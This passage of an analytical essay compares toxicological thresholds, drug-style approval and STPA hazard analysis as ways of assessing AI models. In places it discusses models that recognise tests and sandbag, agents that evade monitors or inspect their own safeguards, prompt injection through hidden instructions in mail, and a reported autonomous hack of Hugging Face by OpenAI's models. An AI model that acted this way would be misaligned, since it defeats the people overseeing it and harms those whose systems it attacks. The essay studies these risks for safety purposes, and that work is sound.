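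Attarwala lists the minimal anticipated biological effect level (MABEL) among the considerations behind the 0.1 mg/kg dose, but the same article's table of lessons from the trial describes the dose as a fraction of the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL). *Beyond Body Weight* (2026), a review of methods for predicting human doses, reports that the European Medicines Agency required MABEL-based doses for high-risk drugs of this type only after the trial. The NOAEL therefore probably influenced the choice of dose more than the MABEL did.

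The agency also called for sentinel dosing, in which one volunteer receives the drug first and the staff wait before treating anyone else. In the TGN1412 trial, the staff treated the sixth volunteer when the first was already showing symptoms. Waiting could have reduced the number of people harmed from six to one, although the dose would still have been unsafe.

Sentinel dosing can't reveal harm that takes months to appear. Animals had tolerated fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, at doses a hundred times higher than patients later received. A pilot study of 43 patients who took it for two or four weeks also found no sign of liver damage at first. In a longer trial in 1993, a patient suddenly developed liver failure in the thirteenth week. The researchers stopped the drug for everyone, but seven more patients became severely ill. Five of them died, and the other two survived only after liver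 transplants.

*Beyond Body Weight* attributes fialuridine's toxicity in humans to a transporter, found only in humans, that lets the drug into mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. This can't be the whole explanation, because Attarwala describes a later study in which woodchucks with hepatitis also developed mitochondrial damage. They seemed well for eight weeks and began to lose weight in the twelfth. A longer animal study might therefore have revealed the danger, which no safety factor applied to the shorter studies could have done. Some harms are too rare or too slow to appear even in long trials, which is one reason regulators continue to monitor drugs after approving them.

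## Whether the toxicological method can be applied to AI models

Toxicologists allow small amounts of untested substances in food by assuming that each one is nearly as toxic as the worst of its class. A developer could try to reason the same way about a model whose capabilities nobody has fully measured, by assuming that it is nearly as capable as the most dangerous models of its class and limiting access to match. The argument needs five premises:

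1. Developers can measure exposure to a model and keep it below a limit.
2. There are enough well-tested models to compare it with.
3. Models that are alike in some observable way have similar capabilities.
4. Harm rises with exposure, and the risk at low exposure is negligible.
5. The model stays the same after the assessment and doesn't act differently because someone is testing it.

This version of the argument is a reconstruction. The calculations, objections and replies below are original too, except where a source is named.

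### Measuring exposure to a model

AI has no agreed equivalent of a contaminant's daily intake per kilogram of body weight. A bill summarised in Legisletter's *H.R. 8094* (2026) would impose disclosure rules on models with more than 10 million monthly users. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can also count and limit its tokens and hours of running time, and restrict the tools it can use.

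These measures can give very different results. A homework helper may have millions of users and no access to anything, while a model that runs unattended for a week with control of a company's payroll may have one user. Evaluators must also decide whose exposure to measure. A contaminant harms the person who swallows it, but a model can attack a company that has never used it. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that members of Congress proposed emergency shutdown powers in July 2026, after OpenAI's models had hacked the AI startup Hugging Face autonomously and without anyone at OpenAI intending it.

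Still, exposure doesn't have to be a single number, and access limits are already in use. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Such limits control who gets a model as well as how much of it they get, which food regulators can't do with a contaminant. The first premise is therefore reasonable for a model on its developer's servers, but it fails for open-weight models because nobody can meter a file people run on their own machines.

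### Too few tested models

The 1996 toxicity data cover 613 chemicals. AISI's study of computing budgets covered at most 12 models, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If tested cases were independent draws from a fixed population, the chance that at least one of n cases falls in the most dangerous 5 percent would be

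1 − 0.95^n

| Number of tested cases | Chance that at least one is in the most dangerous 5 percent |
|---|---|
| 12 (models in the AISI study) | 46% |
| 28 (chemicals in Cramer Class II) | 76% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 448 (chemicals in Cramer Class III) | Almost 100% |

With 12 models, the evaluators have probably never seen a near-worst case. The actual chance that they have seen one is even lower, because models from one company share training text and methods and so are not independent.

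The population of models also changes over time. Developers release models roughly in order of capability, whereas chemists don't discover substances in order of toxicity. Suppose that five successive models can complete hacking tasks that take a person 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. No percentile of those figures exceeds 16 hours, but the next model may complete tasks that take a person 32 hours.

The best reply is to exclude the newest models and use the method only for weaker ones. A small customer-service model that scores well below several thoroughly tested models is inside the known range, and such models far outnumber those at the frontier. Pooling data is difficult even for these weaker models. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that the FDA can combine the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule, whereas findings about one AI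 system may not apply to another.

### What would count as structure

Legislators have mostly sorted models by training computation. A July draft of *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, used a threshold of 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. A developer can measure training computation exactly and knows it early. But PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version beat larger models on some tasks, and the count excludes changes that customers later make to a model.

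Architecture is even less informative, since GPT-3 and PaLM had the same general design. Training data could identify some models that deserve special caution, such as one trained on unpublished pathogen research, but developers seldom reveal their data in detail. The remaining option is to compare models' benchmark profiles, which are their patterns of scores across many tests. This resembles adding cell tests to read-across, as Cronin and Schultz recommend, because both compare what two things do as well as how they are built. However, this comparison can't be made for an untested model, and benchmark scores are only lower bounds on a model's capabilities.

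Chemical structure is an imperfect guide to toxicity too. More and colleagues describe software that sorts substances into Cramer classes, with five extra rules added because the original questions had put several toxic substances in Class I or II. Programs and experts still sometimes classify the same substance differently. But toxicologists could find the misclassified substances by looking at their NOAELs. An evaluator has only a model's best result so far, so they may never learn that the model was in the wrong class.

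The other difficulty is that small changes can greatly alter a model's abilities. Light fine-tuning or a new scaffold can do this while leaving the model's training computation, architecture and original data almost the same. Small changes can matter in chemistry too, as activity cliffs show, but turning heptane into hexane is much harder than writing a better prompt.

### Whether low exposure means low risk

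Suppose each use of a model has a small, independent probability q of causing some catastrophic loss. The probability of at least one such loss in n uses is

1 − (1 − q)^n ≈ nq, when nq is small

If q is one in 100 million, a million uses carry a 1 percent risk of a loss, and a billion uses make one almost certain. Limiting use reduces the risk in proportion, but any use carries some risk. Radiation regulators have long assumed a similar relationship, the linear no-threshold model, in which any dose adds some risk of cancer. The TTC for substances that react with DNA likewise accepts a remaining risk of up to one in a million. Holding the AI model to the same limit would allow 100 uses, and the developer would have to know q to calculate that number.

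If a chemical has a harmless dose, a million people can each take that dose without anyone being hurt. Limiting each person's use of a model doesn't give the same protection against a shared loss, such as a pandemic, because the risks from a million users add up even if each user stays within the limit.

Some harms, however, require a lot of use. The attack on HAWK took 60 hours, and no model finished AISI's simulated network The Last Ones on fewer than 30 million tokens. For tasks like these, a limit on each user's usage works as a threshold, at least until people pool their accounts or newer models need fewer tokens. Such a limit doesn't prevent harm that takes only one short answer, such as the missing step in making a poison.

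Gradual social harms may fit the premise best. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay on environmental health regulation, gives the example of a hiring system that consistently ranks certain candidates lower. Those candidates can apply elsewhere unless most employers use the system, so limiting its market share might prevent much of the harm without an exact measurement of the bias.

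### Models that change, and models that detect tests

Hexane bought next year will be the same substance as hexane tested this year. Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug approval depends on having an identifiable unit of this kind, and that fine-tuning and scaffolds make it hard to say when an AI system has become a new one. Developers can solve part of this problem by keeping a version fixed and computing a digital fingerprint of its file, which would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single parameter. But users can get more from an unchanged model as they discover better methods, whereas hexane's toxicity doesn't depend on the skill of the people exposed to it.

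The toxicological method also assumes that behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use, and this assumption is harder to defend for AI models. Carpenter and Ezell cite concerns that training may encourage advanced models to behave well during tests and differently in deployment. The drug TGN1412 also seemed safe in tests, but an experiment on the right human cells could in principle have exposed the danger. A model that can recognise tests might recognise an improved test too, so improving the test might not expose the danger.

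Models that deliberately underperform on tests would also distort the reference data. Errors in individual toxicity studies partly cancel out across hundreds of chemicals, but if many of the tested models underperform, their capabilities are all underestimated, and adding more models doesn't correct the bias. Evaluators can make underperforming harder by fine-tuning a model on the task or examining its internal workings, but neither method is reliable enough to establish the premise for a model that is good at detecting tests.

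### A sketch of an AI threshold

The premises of the toxicological method hold well enough in some cases to make a limited version worth sketching. The design below is original, and its numbers are only illustrative.

The dataset would need a counterpart to the NOAEL. One candidate is the largest token budget at which a model failed every task on an agreed list of dangerous tasks, using the best tools the testers had. Call this budget B. For each class of models, an assessor would find B₅, the value that only 5 percent of the budgets fall below, and divide it by a safety factor F:

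limit for each user = B₅ / F

If B₅ were 30 million tokens, the smallest budget that was enough for The Last Ones, and F were 100, each user could use 300,000 tokens on a task. That is more than the 64,000 usually allowed in published tests on Humanity's Last Exam, but less than the 500,000 to 16 million usually allowed on SWE-Bench Pro. The limit would permit question answering but rule out much ordinary programming. One simulated network is also a very poor basis for B₅, since models complete many shorter hacking tasks with far fewer tokens.

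| Part of the TTC | Counterpart for AI | Whether anyone could build it now |
|---|---|---|
| Collection of NOAELs | B for at least 59 models, all tested by the same methods | Partly, if developers kept old models available and evaluators shared results |
| Cramer classes | Groups based on benchmark profile, training computation and type of data | Only roughly |
| 5th percentile | B₅ for models weaker than the best tested ones | Not with the current number of tested models |
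| Factor of 100 | Allowance for better elicitation, skilled users and pooled accounts | No, because there is no evidence for a particular number |
| Excluded groups | Models and uses outside the data, or with special dangers | Yes |
| Estimate of intake | Tokens, running time and permissions for each user | Yes, on the developer's own servers |

The safety factor is the part that most needs research. Toxicology's factor of 100 covers differences in sensitivity, and there is no reason to expect the same number to cover the elicitation gap. Evaluators could begin to estimate F by retesting each model a year later with newer tools and methods and recording how far B had fallen. If the largest fall were twentyfold, F should be at least 20.

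The list of exclusions could be written today. It should include:

- models with more training computation or higher benchmark scores than any in the dataset
- open-weight models, and hosted models that customers can fine-tune freely
- models trained on specialised dangerous data
- models that perform differently when they detect a test
- any use in which one answer could cause the loss

This excludes every new frontier model. Assessors similarly can't use the TTC for the active ingredient of a pesticide. More and colleagues recommend the method for screening, either to decide that an exposure is too low to worry about or to choose which substances to investigate first. An AI threshold could fairly soon help evaluators with little time choose which of hundreds of lesser models to investigate first. A limit that developers could rely on would take longer. Toxicologists had the Cramer classes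 in 1978 but didn't have limits based on them until 1996.

### Comparisons with persistent chemicals

*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* compares AI with PFAS, synthetic chemicals that persist in the environment and in people's blood. Toxicologists at DuPont noticed in about 1961 that low doses seemed to enlarge rats' livers. The company suppressed the evidence, and the chemicals spread into clothing, food packaging and water before public research caught up. The essay predicts that some harms from AI will build up in the same way, unnoticed and at low doses.

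It offers little direct evidence for that prediction, and is stronger on how regulators decide under uncertainty. In the 1970s, US agencies produced very different risk estimates from the same studies because they extrapolated to low doses differently. A 1983 report by the National Research Council, known as the Red Book, divided risk assessment into identifying hazards, relating dose to response, assessing exposure and characterising the overall risk. It also separated these steps from the political decision about how much risk to accept. The essay recommends the same separation for AI, since developers who choose the test method can settle in advance whether a model looks fit for release.

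For the threshold sketched above, choosing F = 1,000 instead of F = 10 would change the limit a hundredfold. With no data to support either number, the choice would be a decision about acceptable risk that looked like a scientific finding. The essay's example of such a decision is a 2025 executive order that, without citing new evidence, directed the US nuclear regulator to reconsider the linear no-threshold model and adopt fixed radiation limits.

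The essay concedes that the set of chemicals is reasonably finite, while new AI models keep appearing and minor changes can alter their safety. A second problem is that EFSA does not apply the threshold of toxicological concern (TTC) to substances that accumulate in the body, as many PFAS do. The more AI resembles PFAS, the weaker the case for a similar threshold for AI.

### Approval on the model of drug regulation

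Models that a threshold can't cover need direct testing, and several writers want a regulator to require it before release, as the FDA does for drugs. Anderljung and colleagues raised the possibility of requiring a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps to develop one, in a passage that the AI Now Institute quotes. *Certified Safe* (2024) defines approval regulation as a scheme where a firm cannot legally market a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator approves it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety.

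The main attraction is that companies would have an incentive to produce evidence. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that drug companies comply because they can't enter the market otherwise, whereas rich technology firms often treat fines as a budget item. Carpenter and Ezell add that drug companies have a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator because they will need approval for their next product too.

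They doubt, however, that frontier AI meets the conditions that make drug approval work. Drug regulators know most of what can go wrong. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and regulators have established ways to measure the damage and its consequences. AI evaluators have to look for harms that may never have happened before, but they tend to test for the ones they have already imagined. Banks' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis had the same weakness, because they didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. Even an unapproved model could also do harm if somebody stole it, whereas a rejected drug is harmless on the shelf.

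Approval doesn't guarantee that testing continues, either. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. They still leave open the possibility of approval for AI, since training a frontier model takes so much computation that regulators might detect it, and a small number of developers would be easier to supervise.

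A trial release modeled on a drug trial would also give limited assurance. If 10,000 people used a model without incident, a regulator could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 3 users in 10,000 would cause one. Among 10 million users, that would still allow up to 3,000 incidents. Drug trials can miss rare side effects for the same reason, but a side effect harms the patient who took the drug, while one misuse of a model could harm thousands of people who never used it.

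In 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested vetting AI models "just like an FDA drug", as Just Security reported. The draft order that followed was much weaker. According to *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026), it was voluntary, expressly ruled out licensing, and gave classified testing to the National Security Agency. Görgen objects that the FDA is a civilian body whose evaluations are public and whose decisions people can challenge in court. President Trump withdrew the draft in May, then signed a version in June that cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30 (Michigan Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). The White House finished its testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News reported on it (*White House framework for testing AI models remains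 hidden*, 2026).

Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, opposes drug-style approval because he expects it to lead to political favouritism, legal uncertainty and a regulator captured by the industry. But he considers the informal process worse. When Anthropic widened access to two of its models, the government imposed export controls that forced the company to shut them down, without publishing a standard for what would make them safe. A formal agency would at least have to publish reasons and hear appeals. This is a good argument for putting the rules in law, but it has no bearing on whether a formal agency would be better at finding unknown capabilities.

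*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills now before Congress. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models even before internal use. That would help with Carpenter and Ezell's worry about models that are dangerous before release, but most of the act's measures would take 18 months to begin. Meanwhile, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

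Whichever body does the testing, its approval can be no more reliable than its elicitation of the model's capabilities. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly argues that a requirement to test before release would be only as effective as the capacity of CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, allows. The centre would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

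## Analysing hazards from losses and permissions instead of capabilities

An analyst can look for hazards by measuring a model's capabilities and then rating the hazards they create. Because engineers decide what the model is connected to and who monitors it, even when nobody knows everything it can do, the analyst can instead list the losses to avoid and work back to the permissions that could cause them. Permissions here are the tools, data, accounts and actions available to the deployed system.

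### Capabilities first: OpenAI's analysis of Codex

In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) describe how OpenAI analysed Codex, a GPT model it had fine-tuned on public code. They concede that evaluating capabilities before assessing risks may seem counter-intuitive, but they didn't yet know enough about Codex to start with a traditional risk assessment.

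They listed skills that programmers need and gave Codex problems that called for them. Codex could keep track of two or three related variables but struggled with four or more. It wrote poor code for programs that do several things at once. It did best on problems that fitted into one function or module (a self-contained piece of a program) and struggled to plan programs with several modules. These findings were approximate, because an expert had to judge the outputs and changing one word in a request often determined whether the code was right.

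Khlaaf and colleagues then rated each hazard on a standard grid. Severity runs from 1, which includes deaths, to 4, which means no long-term harm. Probability runs from A (frequent) to E (improbable). They had too little data to calculate probabilities, so they judged them from the results of the capability tests.

| Severity | A: frequent | B: probable | C: occasional | D: remote | E: improbable |
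|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: catastrophic | Stop | Stop | Stop | Senior managers decide | Acceptable after review |
| 2: critical | Stop | Stop | Senior managers decide | Senior managers decide | Acceptable after review |
| 3: major | Stop | Senior managers decide | Senior managers decide | Acceptable after review | Acceptable after review |
| 4: minor | Acceptable after review | Acceptable after review | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

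Khlaaf and colleagues gave a rating of 1E to the hazard that a hostile government or political group would use Codex to help build a weapons or aerospace system. The 1 was for the people such a system could kill, and the E was because Codex could write code only for narrow, tightly specified tasks. A manager could therefore accept the hazard after a review. Another hazard was that Codex would respond to buggy code by adding more bugs, which required no great ability. They initially rated it 2B, which means stop and fix the problem.

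"A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models" proposes controlling the weapons hazard by limiting how fast users can generate code and how many helper functions Codex can write. It estimates that these limits would change the rating from 1E to 3E. It is hard to see why slower code generation would make a finished weapon less deadly, and both ratings lead to the same decision.

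### How a capability-based rating expires

Khlaaf and colleagues warned that the weapons risk could rise as the model advanced, and called for continuous evaluation. The reason they gave for the E no longer holds for leading models. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. Bun had 535,496 lines of code in 1,448 files. The work took 11 days in May 2026, with up to about 64 copies of the model running at once, and would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

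The new version passed Bun's whole test suite before Sumner merged it. He later counted 19 known regressions, things that had worked before the translation and then didn't, and all have since been fixed. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, but the translation is more than a demonstration, since Willison quotes him as saying that Claude Code releases from 17 June onwards run on it.

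This doesn't show that a model could design a weapons system. The old code gave Claude an exact specification, and the tests made more than a million automatic checks of the result. In the hazard from the Codex analysis, the model starts from a general statement of what the system is for, with no working version to copy. An analyst could still argue for a D or even an E, but would need to give a new reason, perhaps that weapons also require materials and factories. If the probability rose by only two steps, the rating would go from 1E, which a manager can accept, to 1C, which means stop.

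One remedy is to write an expiry condition beside each rating, such as "E, as long as the model fails at programs with more than one module". The analyst would then know which test result should lead them to reconsider the rating. The test would still need to elicit the model's capabilities thoroughly. Sumner used about 50 automated workflows in which some copies of Claude wrote code and others, which could see only the changes, looked for faults.

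### Losses first: the four steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the losses and treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, whether or not any part has broken. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a planned test in which a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. The software would substitute a different missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile instead. Every component worked as designed, but apparently nobody involved in the test knew about the substitution feature.

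The analysis has four steps:

1. The analysts list the losses and the hazards that could lead to them, then turn each hazard into a constraint. "Two aircraft fly too close together" becomes "aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart".
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each process, the commands each controller can give and the feedback it gets. Controllers can be people, organisations or software.
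3. They consider four ways in which each command could be unsafe: the controller doesn't give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too short a time.
4. They look for reasons why a controller might do any of these things, and why a safe command might not take effect.

In the caustic soda plant, for example, an operator might leave the pump running because the gauge shows the vessel 60 percent full when it is 95 percent full. The gauge may be broken, or it may be working but showing a reading from ten minutes ago. A search for broken parts would find only the first cause.

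None of the steps starts with a list of everything the system can do. A stranger reading the company's payroll is a loss whether a highly capable model or a careless clerk caused it. The second step does require a list of the commands a controller can give, but for an AI system these are mostly permissions that the engineers chose. Leveson and Thomas also stress that an arrow in the diagram doesn't mean the recipient will obey the command. An analyst can therefore include a language model without assuming it will follow instructions.

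Leveson and Thomas say that in comparisons with older methods, STPA has found every cause the older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. But they promote the method, and the evidence they cite comes from workshops devoted to it. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply STPA to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, and say they know of no hazard analysis technique that can guarantee finding every hazard.

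### A coding agent inside an AI company

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to an AI agent that writes code for the company that developed it. They had no access to a real company's operations, so they used public documents to construct a typical example. The three controllers in their diagram are a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent, and the process they control is the company's code.

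One of the eight hazards in the analysis is that the safeguards don't match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy. This hazard leads to two main constraints. The first is that safeguards must always match or exceed what the model can do. The second is that if they don't, the company must detect the mismatch, then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to work that the existing ones can cover.

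The second constraint brings back the original problem, because somebody has to detect the mismatch. Suppose the safeguards are adequate for a model that solves up to 50 of 100 hacking exercises. The model solves 40 in the company's own tests, but an outsider with a better scaffold could get it to solve 60. The company is already in the hazardous state, even though its own test result is 10 exercises below the limit. In the notation used earlier, the safeguards have to match C(R), but the company can observe only M.

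Other hazards in the same analysis depend much less on capability. The safety team can shut down a running copy of the agent, and one unsafe control action is to do this too late, after the agent has produced something harmful. The team may recognise the danger but have to wait for approval, or the alert may sit in a queue. At the company Carlucci and colleagues describe, a flagged session reaches a human reviewer about 30 minutes after it ends. An agent that took one action every ten seconds could take another 180 in that time, and other automated systems might already have picked up its code.

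A company can measure both delays and speeds. Carlucci and colleagues propose a constraint that slows the agent down, or holds back its output, whenever the reviewers can't keep up. That would help however capable the agent was, so nobody would have to determine its capabilities.

They also used two related methods. One, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), applies similar reasoning to a written plan before a detailed design exists. Treating the companies' published safety frameworks as the plan, they found that an executive could authorise temporary use of a model before a full audit, but the documents named nobody with the authority to pause or restrict it. Companies may have given someone that authority without publishing it. If they haven't, it is unclear who would act if the tests revealed a mismatch.

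Analysts use the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to look for ways that normal variations in everyday work can combine to cause an accident without any single failure. Carlucci and colleagues found several gradual patterns, such as staff removing alerts that had never caught anything. They also found an abrupt one, which they call model swap discontinuity. When the company upgrades the agent, the agent's behaviour can change suddenly while the monitoring is still calibrated to the old model. For example, an alert tuned to clumsy attempts to open a forbidden file might miss a neater attempt by the new model. The company knows when it changes models, so it could restrict the new one until it has recalibrated the monitoring.

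These findings describe what could go wrong in a plausible company, but Carlucci and colleagues did not confirm that any of it happens in a real one. They used a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios and group them into roughly 30 types, and they describe the results as candidates. Other analysts might have drawn a different diagram and found different hazards. FRAM also assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it would be poorly suited to analysing a model that deliberately evades its monitors.

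### An assistant that can read mail, send mail and pay

Another hazard on Carlucci and colleagues' list is an AI system with more permissions than its task requires. The constraint is to grant only the permissions the task requires and to revoke any others before the system uses them. This is much easier to check than a constraint on capabilities, because engineers can look up which permissions they have granted.

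Suppose a small business gives an AI assistant permission to read the owner's mail, send mail in the owner's name and pay up to $500 a day in bills. An analyst who doesn't know how capable the assistant is can still list harmful things it could do with each permission.

| Permission | Harm that requires no particular skill | What limits the direct loss |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Overlooks an urgent message, or follows instructions that a stranger has hidden in one | The contents of the mailbox, for a leak |
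| Send mail | Sends the payroll to the wrong person, insults a customer or agrees to a bad contract | The number of messages, and what the owner's word can commit the business to |
| Pay | Pays a fraudster, or pays the same bill twice | $500 a day until somebody stops it |

Permissions can also be dangerous in combination. An assistant that can both read and send mail can forward an email containing the payroll to an outsider in one step. It couldn't leak the payroll this way if it had no way to communicate with outsiders or no permission to read mail.

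STPA's four kinds of unsafe control action all apply to the payments. The assistant could fail to pay an insurance premium, pay a fake invoice, pay a supplier before the goods arrive, or keep paying for a subscription that the owner has cancelled. The spending limit caps only the losses from payments the assistant makes. If the assistant misses the premium and the building burns down, the loss could be hundreds of times the daily limit.

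For harm done by paying, the most the business can lose directly is

maximum loss = d × t

where d is the daily limit and t is the number of days until somebody notices and stops the payments. If the owner checks the account once a week, the maximum is about $3,500. If the assistant pays from a separate account that holds only $1,000 and has no overdraft, the maximum is $1,000 however long it takes the owner to notice. These figures are the same for an assistant that can barely read an invoice and for one that could plan an elaborate fraud.

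This works only if the bank enforces the limit. An instruction telling the assistant not to spend more than $500 doesn't prevent it from doing so. The owner also needs to be able to withdraw the permission. Carlucci and colleagues list a scenario in which someone changes a system's permissions but the system keeps its old access through a stored credential. In that case, t keeps growing after the owner believes the problem is over.

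The company that supplies the assistant faces a much larger loss than any one customer does. If 100,000 businesses use it and someone messages them all with the same hidden instruction, the assistants could pay out $50 million in a day without any of them exceeding its limit. The supplier therefore needs its own limit on total payments, or on payments to any one new recipient.

The business could reduce the possible losses further, without testing the assistant, by restricting payments to a fixed list of suppliers and letting the assistant reply only to people who have already written to the owner. These restrictions make the assistant less useful, but the owner can judge that drawback more easily than the assistant's unknown abilities.

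### Harms that permissions do not limit

A chatbot with no tools still has permission to show text to its user. If that text supplies the missing step in making a poison, the size of the loss depends on what the user does with it, so denying the chatbot access to mail or money doesn't limit the loss. The developer could filter the text, but would then need a list of the chatbot's capabilities to decide what dangerous information the filter should detect, and that list might omit a field nobody had thought of.

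Persuasion creates a similar problem. The assistant can't pay more than $500, but it can write to the company's accountant, who can pay $50,000. The assistant can therefore bring about anything that the people it writes to are able to do and agree to do, and how often they agree depends partly on how persuasive it is.

Human approval is a weaker control than a bank limit for the same reason. In another FRAM pattern that Carlucci and colleagues describe, the coding agent submits its changes with an explanation. The reviewer reads the explanation first and tends to check that the code fits it, instead of judging the code independently. They argue that this would affect even a careful reviewer with plenty of time. An agent that wrote more convincing explanations would presumably get more bad code approved.

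A model may also be good at getting around its limits. A list of permissions describes what the model is supposed to be allowed to do, but the software that enforces those limits may have flaws. In the composite company that Carlucci and colleagues assembled from public documents, coding agents can inspect the code of their own safeguards, and the company knows of ways to evade monitoring that it hasn't fully fixed. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models shows that the concern is real.

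Limits differ in how much skill it takes to defeat them. A model can ignore an instruction in its prompt without any skill, whereas getting past a software check may require finding a flaw. Keeping only $1,000 in an account is a stronger limit still, because the rest of the money isn't there to take. The analyst can prefer stronger limits without knowing the model's exact abilities, but any claim that a software limit will hold rests partly on an assumption about what the model can't do.

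Barrett and colleagues leave open whether their approach would work for very advanced AI. If nobody could control such a system, no effective control structure would exist. They suggest that trying to draw one could still be worthwhile, because it might show designers that they should not build the system.

### Whether assuming the worst makes everything hazardous

A manager might object that analysts who assume a system has every ability nobody has ruled out will never approve anything. The Codex grid supports this objection. Analysts who don't know how probable a hazard is and assume the worst have to put it in column A, where a severity of 1, 2 or 3 means stop and only minor hazards can pass. OpenAI could hardly have released Codex under that rule.

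Leveson and Thomas call STPA a worst-case method, but they count a state as a hazard only if the engineers want to prevent it. "Aircraft in flight" is not a hazard, even though the aircraft could crash in bad enough conditions, because aircraft are meant to fly. Similarly, "the assistant can send mail" is not a hazard, but "the assistant sends payroll data outside the business" is.

This keeps the list of hazards sensible, but it doesn't help with the ratings. Limiting permissions does, because it reduces severity. Suppose the business used a similar grid for money, with bankruptcy as 1 and a loss it could easily absorb as 4. An assistant with full access to the company's accounts would be in the top row, and one with a $1,000 account might be in the bottom row, where even a frequent loss is acceptable after review. An analyst who can't justify a lower probability for a hazard can therefore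 still reduce its severity by limiting permissions.

The objection still applies to hazards that permissions can't move to a lower row. Dangerous knowledge in text stays in the top row whatever tools the model has. To accept that hazard, a developer needs a reason to think the loss is improbable, such as evidence about what the model knows or strict control over who can use it.

A company also can't use worst-case analysis to decide how much usefulness to give up for safety, because the safest payment limit, for example, is $0. Khlaaf and colleagues recommend reducing risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable, which means weighing the benefit of each control against its cost. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they could lead to, but that leaves out how often the losses would occur. Carlucci and colleagues didn't rank their hazards, because estimates of likelihood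 from public documents would have looked more precise than they were.

### Whether safety is a property of models or systems

The choice between starting from capabilities and permissions relates to a dispute over where safety can be assessed. In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question by looking at a model alone. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself is ordinary, and the harm is in the web page or attachment, which the model that wrote the email may never receive. A developer could ensure that a model never wrote phishing emails only by making it refuse to write any emails.

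They make a similar argument about disinformation. A model that refused to write anything false could still summarise true stories for someone who meant to present them misleadingly. They cite research in which true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false content did. They conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model, as email scanners and lists of dangerous websites already are.

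Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They also accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful whatever anyone does with them, and that developers should train models to refuse to produce them.

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or the setting where people use it, and he objects to blanket statements that exclude either. This is compatible with much of what Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, since they say that work on the model isn't useless. A developer can believe that a model's safety depends on its surroundings and still find that changing the model is the easiest way to improve its safety.

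McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call the two kinds of work downstream and upstream safety. Downstream safety assesses a system where people will use it, as engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. Upstream safety covers questions that matter across many uses, such as whether a model can evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

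STPA supports the system side more than the model side, but not completely. Leveson and Thomas describe safety as an emergent property, meaning it comes from how the parts of a system interact, but they say engineers have to control the individual parts as well as the interactions. Barrett and colleagues add that an AI could operate exactly as its developer trained it and still create a hazard.

The phishing argument is strongest when a model does one small part of a job. An agent that finds the victims, writes the emails and builds the false website has much more of the context, so its developer has a better chance of training it to refuse. A criminal could respond by splitting the job among several innocent-looking sessions. The company hosting the model might still notice the pattern across one customer's account, which is a defence in the system rather than in the model.

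Open-weight models are the hardest case for the system view, because the developer doesn't control the tools, permissions or monitoring that users will add. Other people can still protect the likely targets, for example by fixing software flaws or screening orders for dangerous materials. But to show that publishing the model is safe, the developer needs evidence about what the model cannot do rather than a list of permissions.

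## Safety cases and safety margins when capability tests are incomplete

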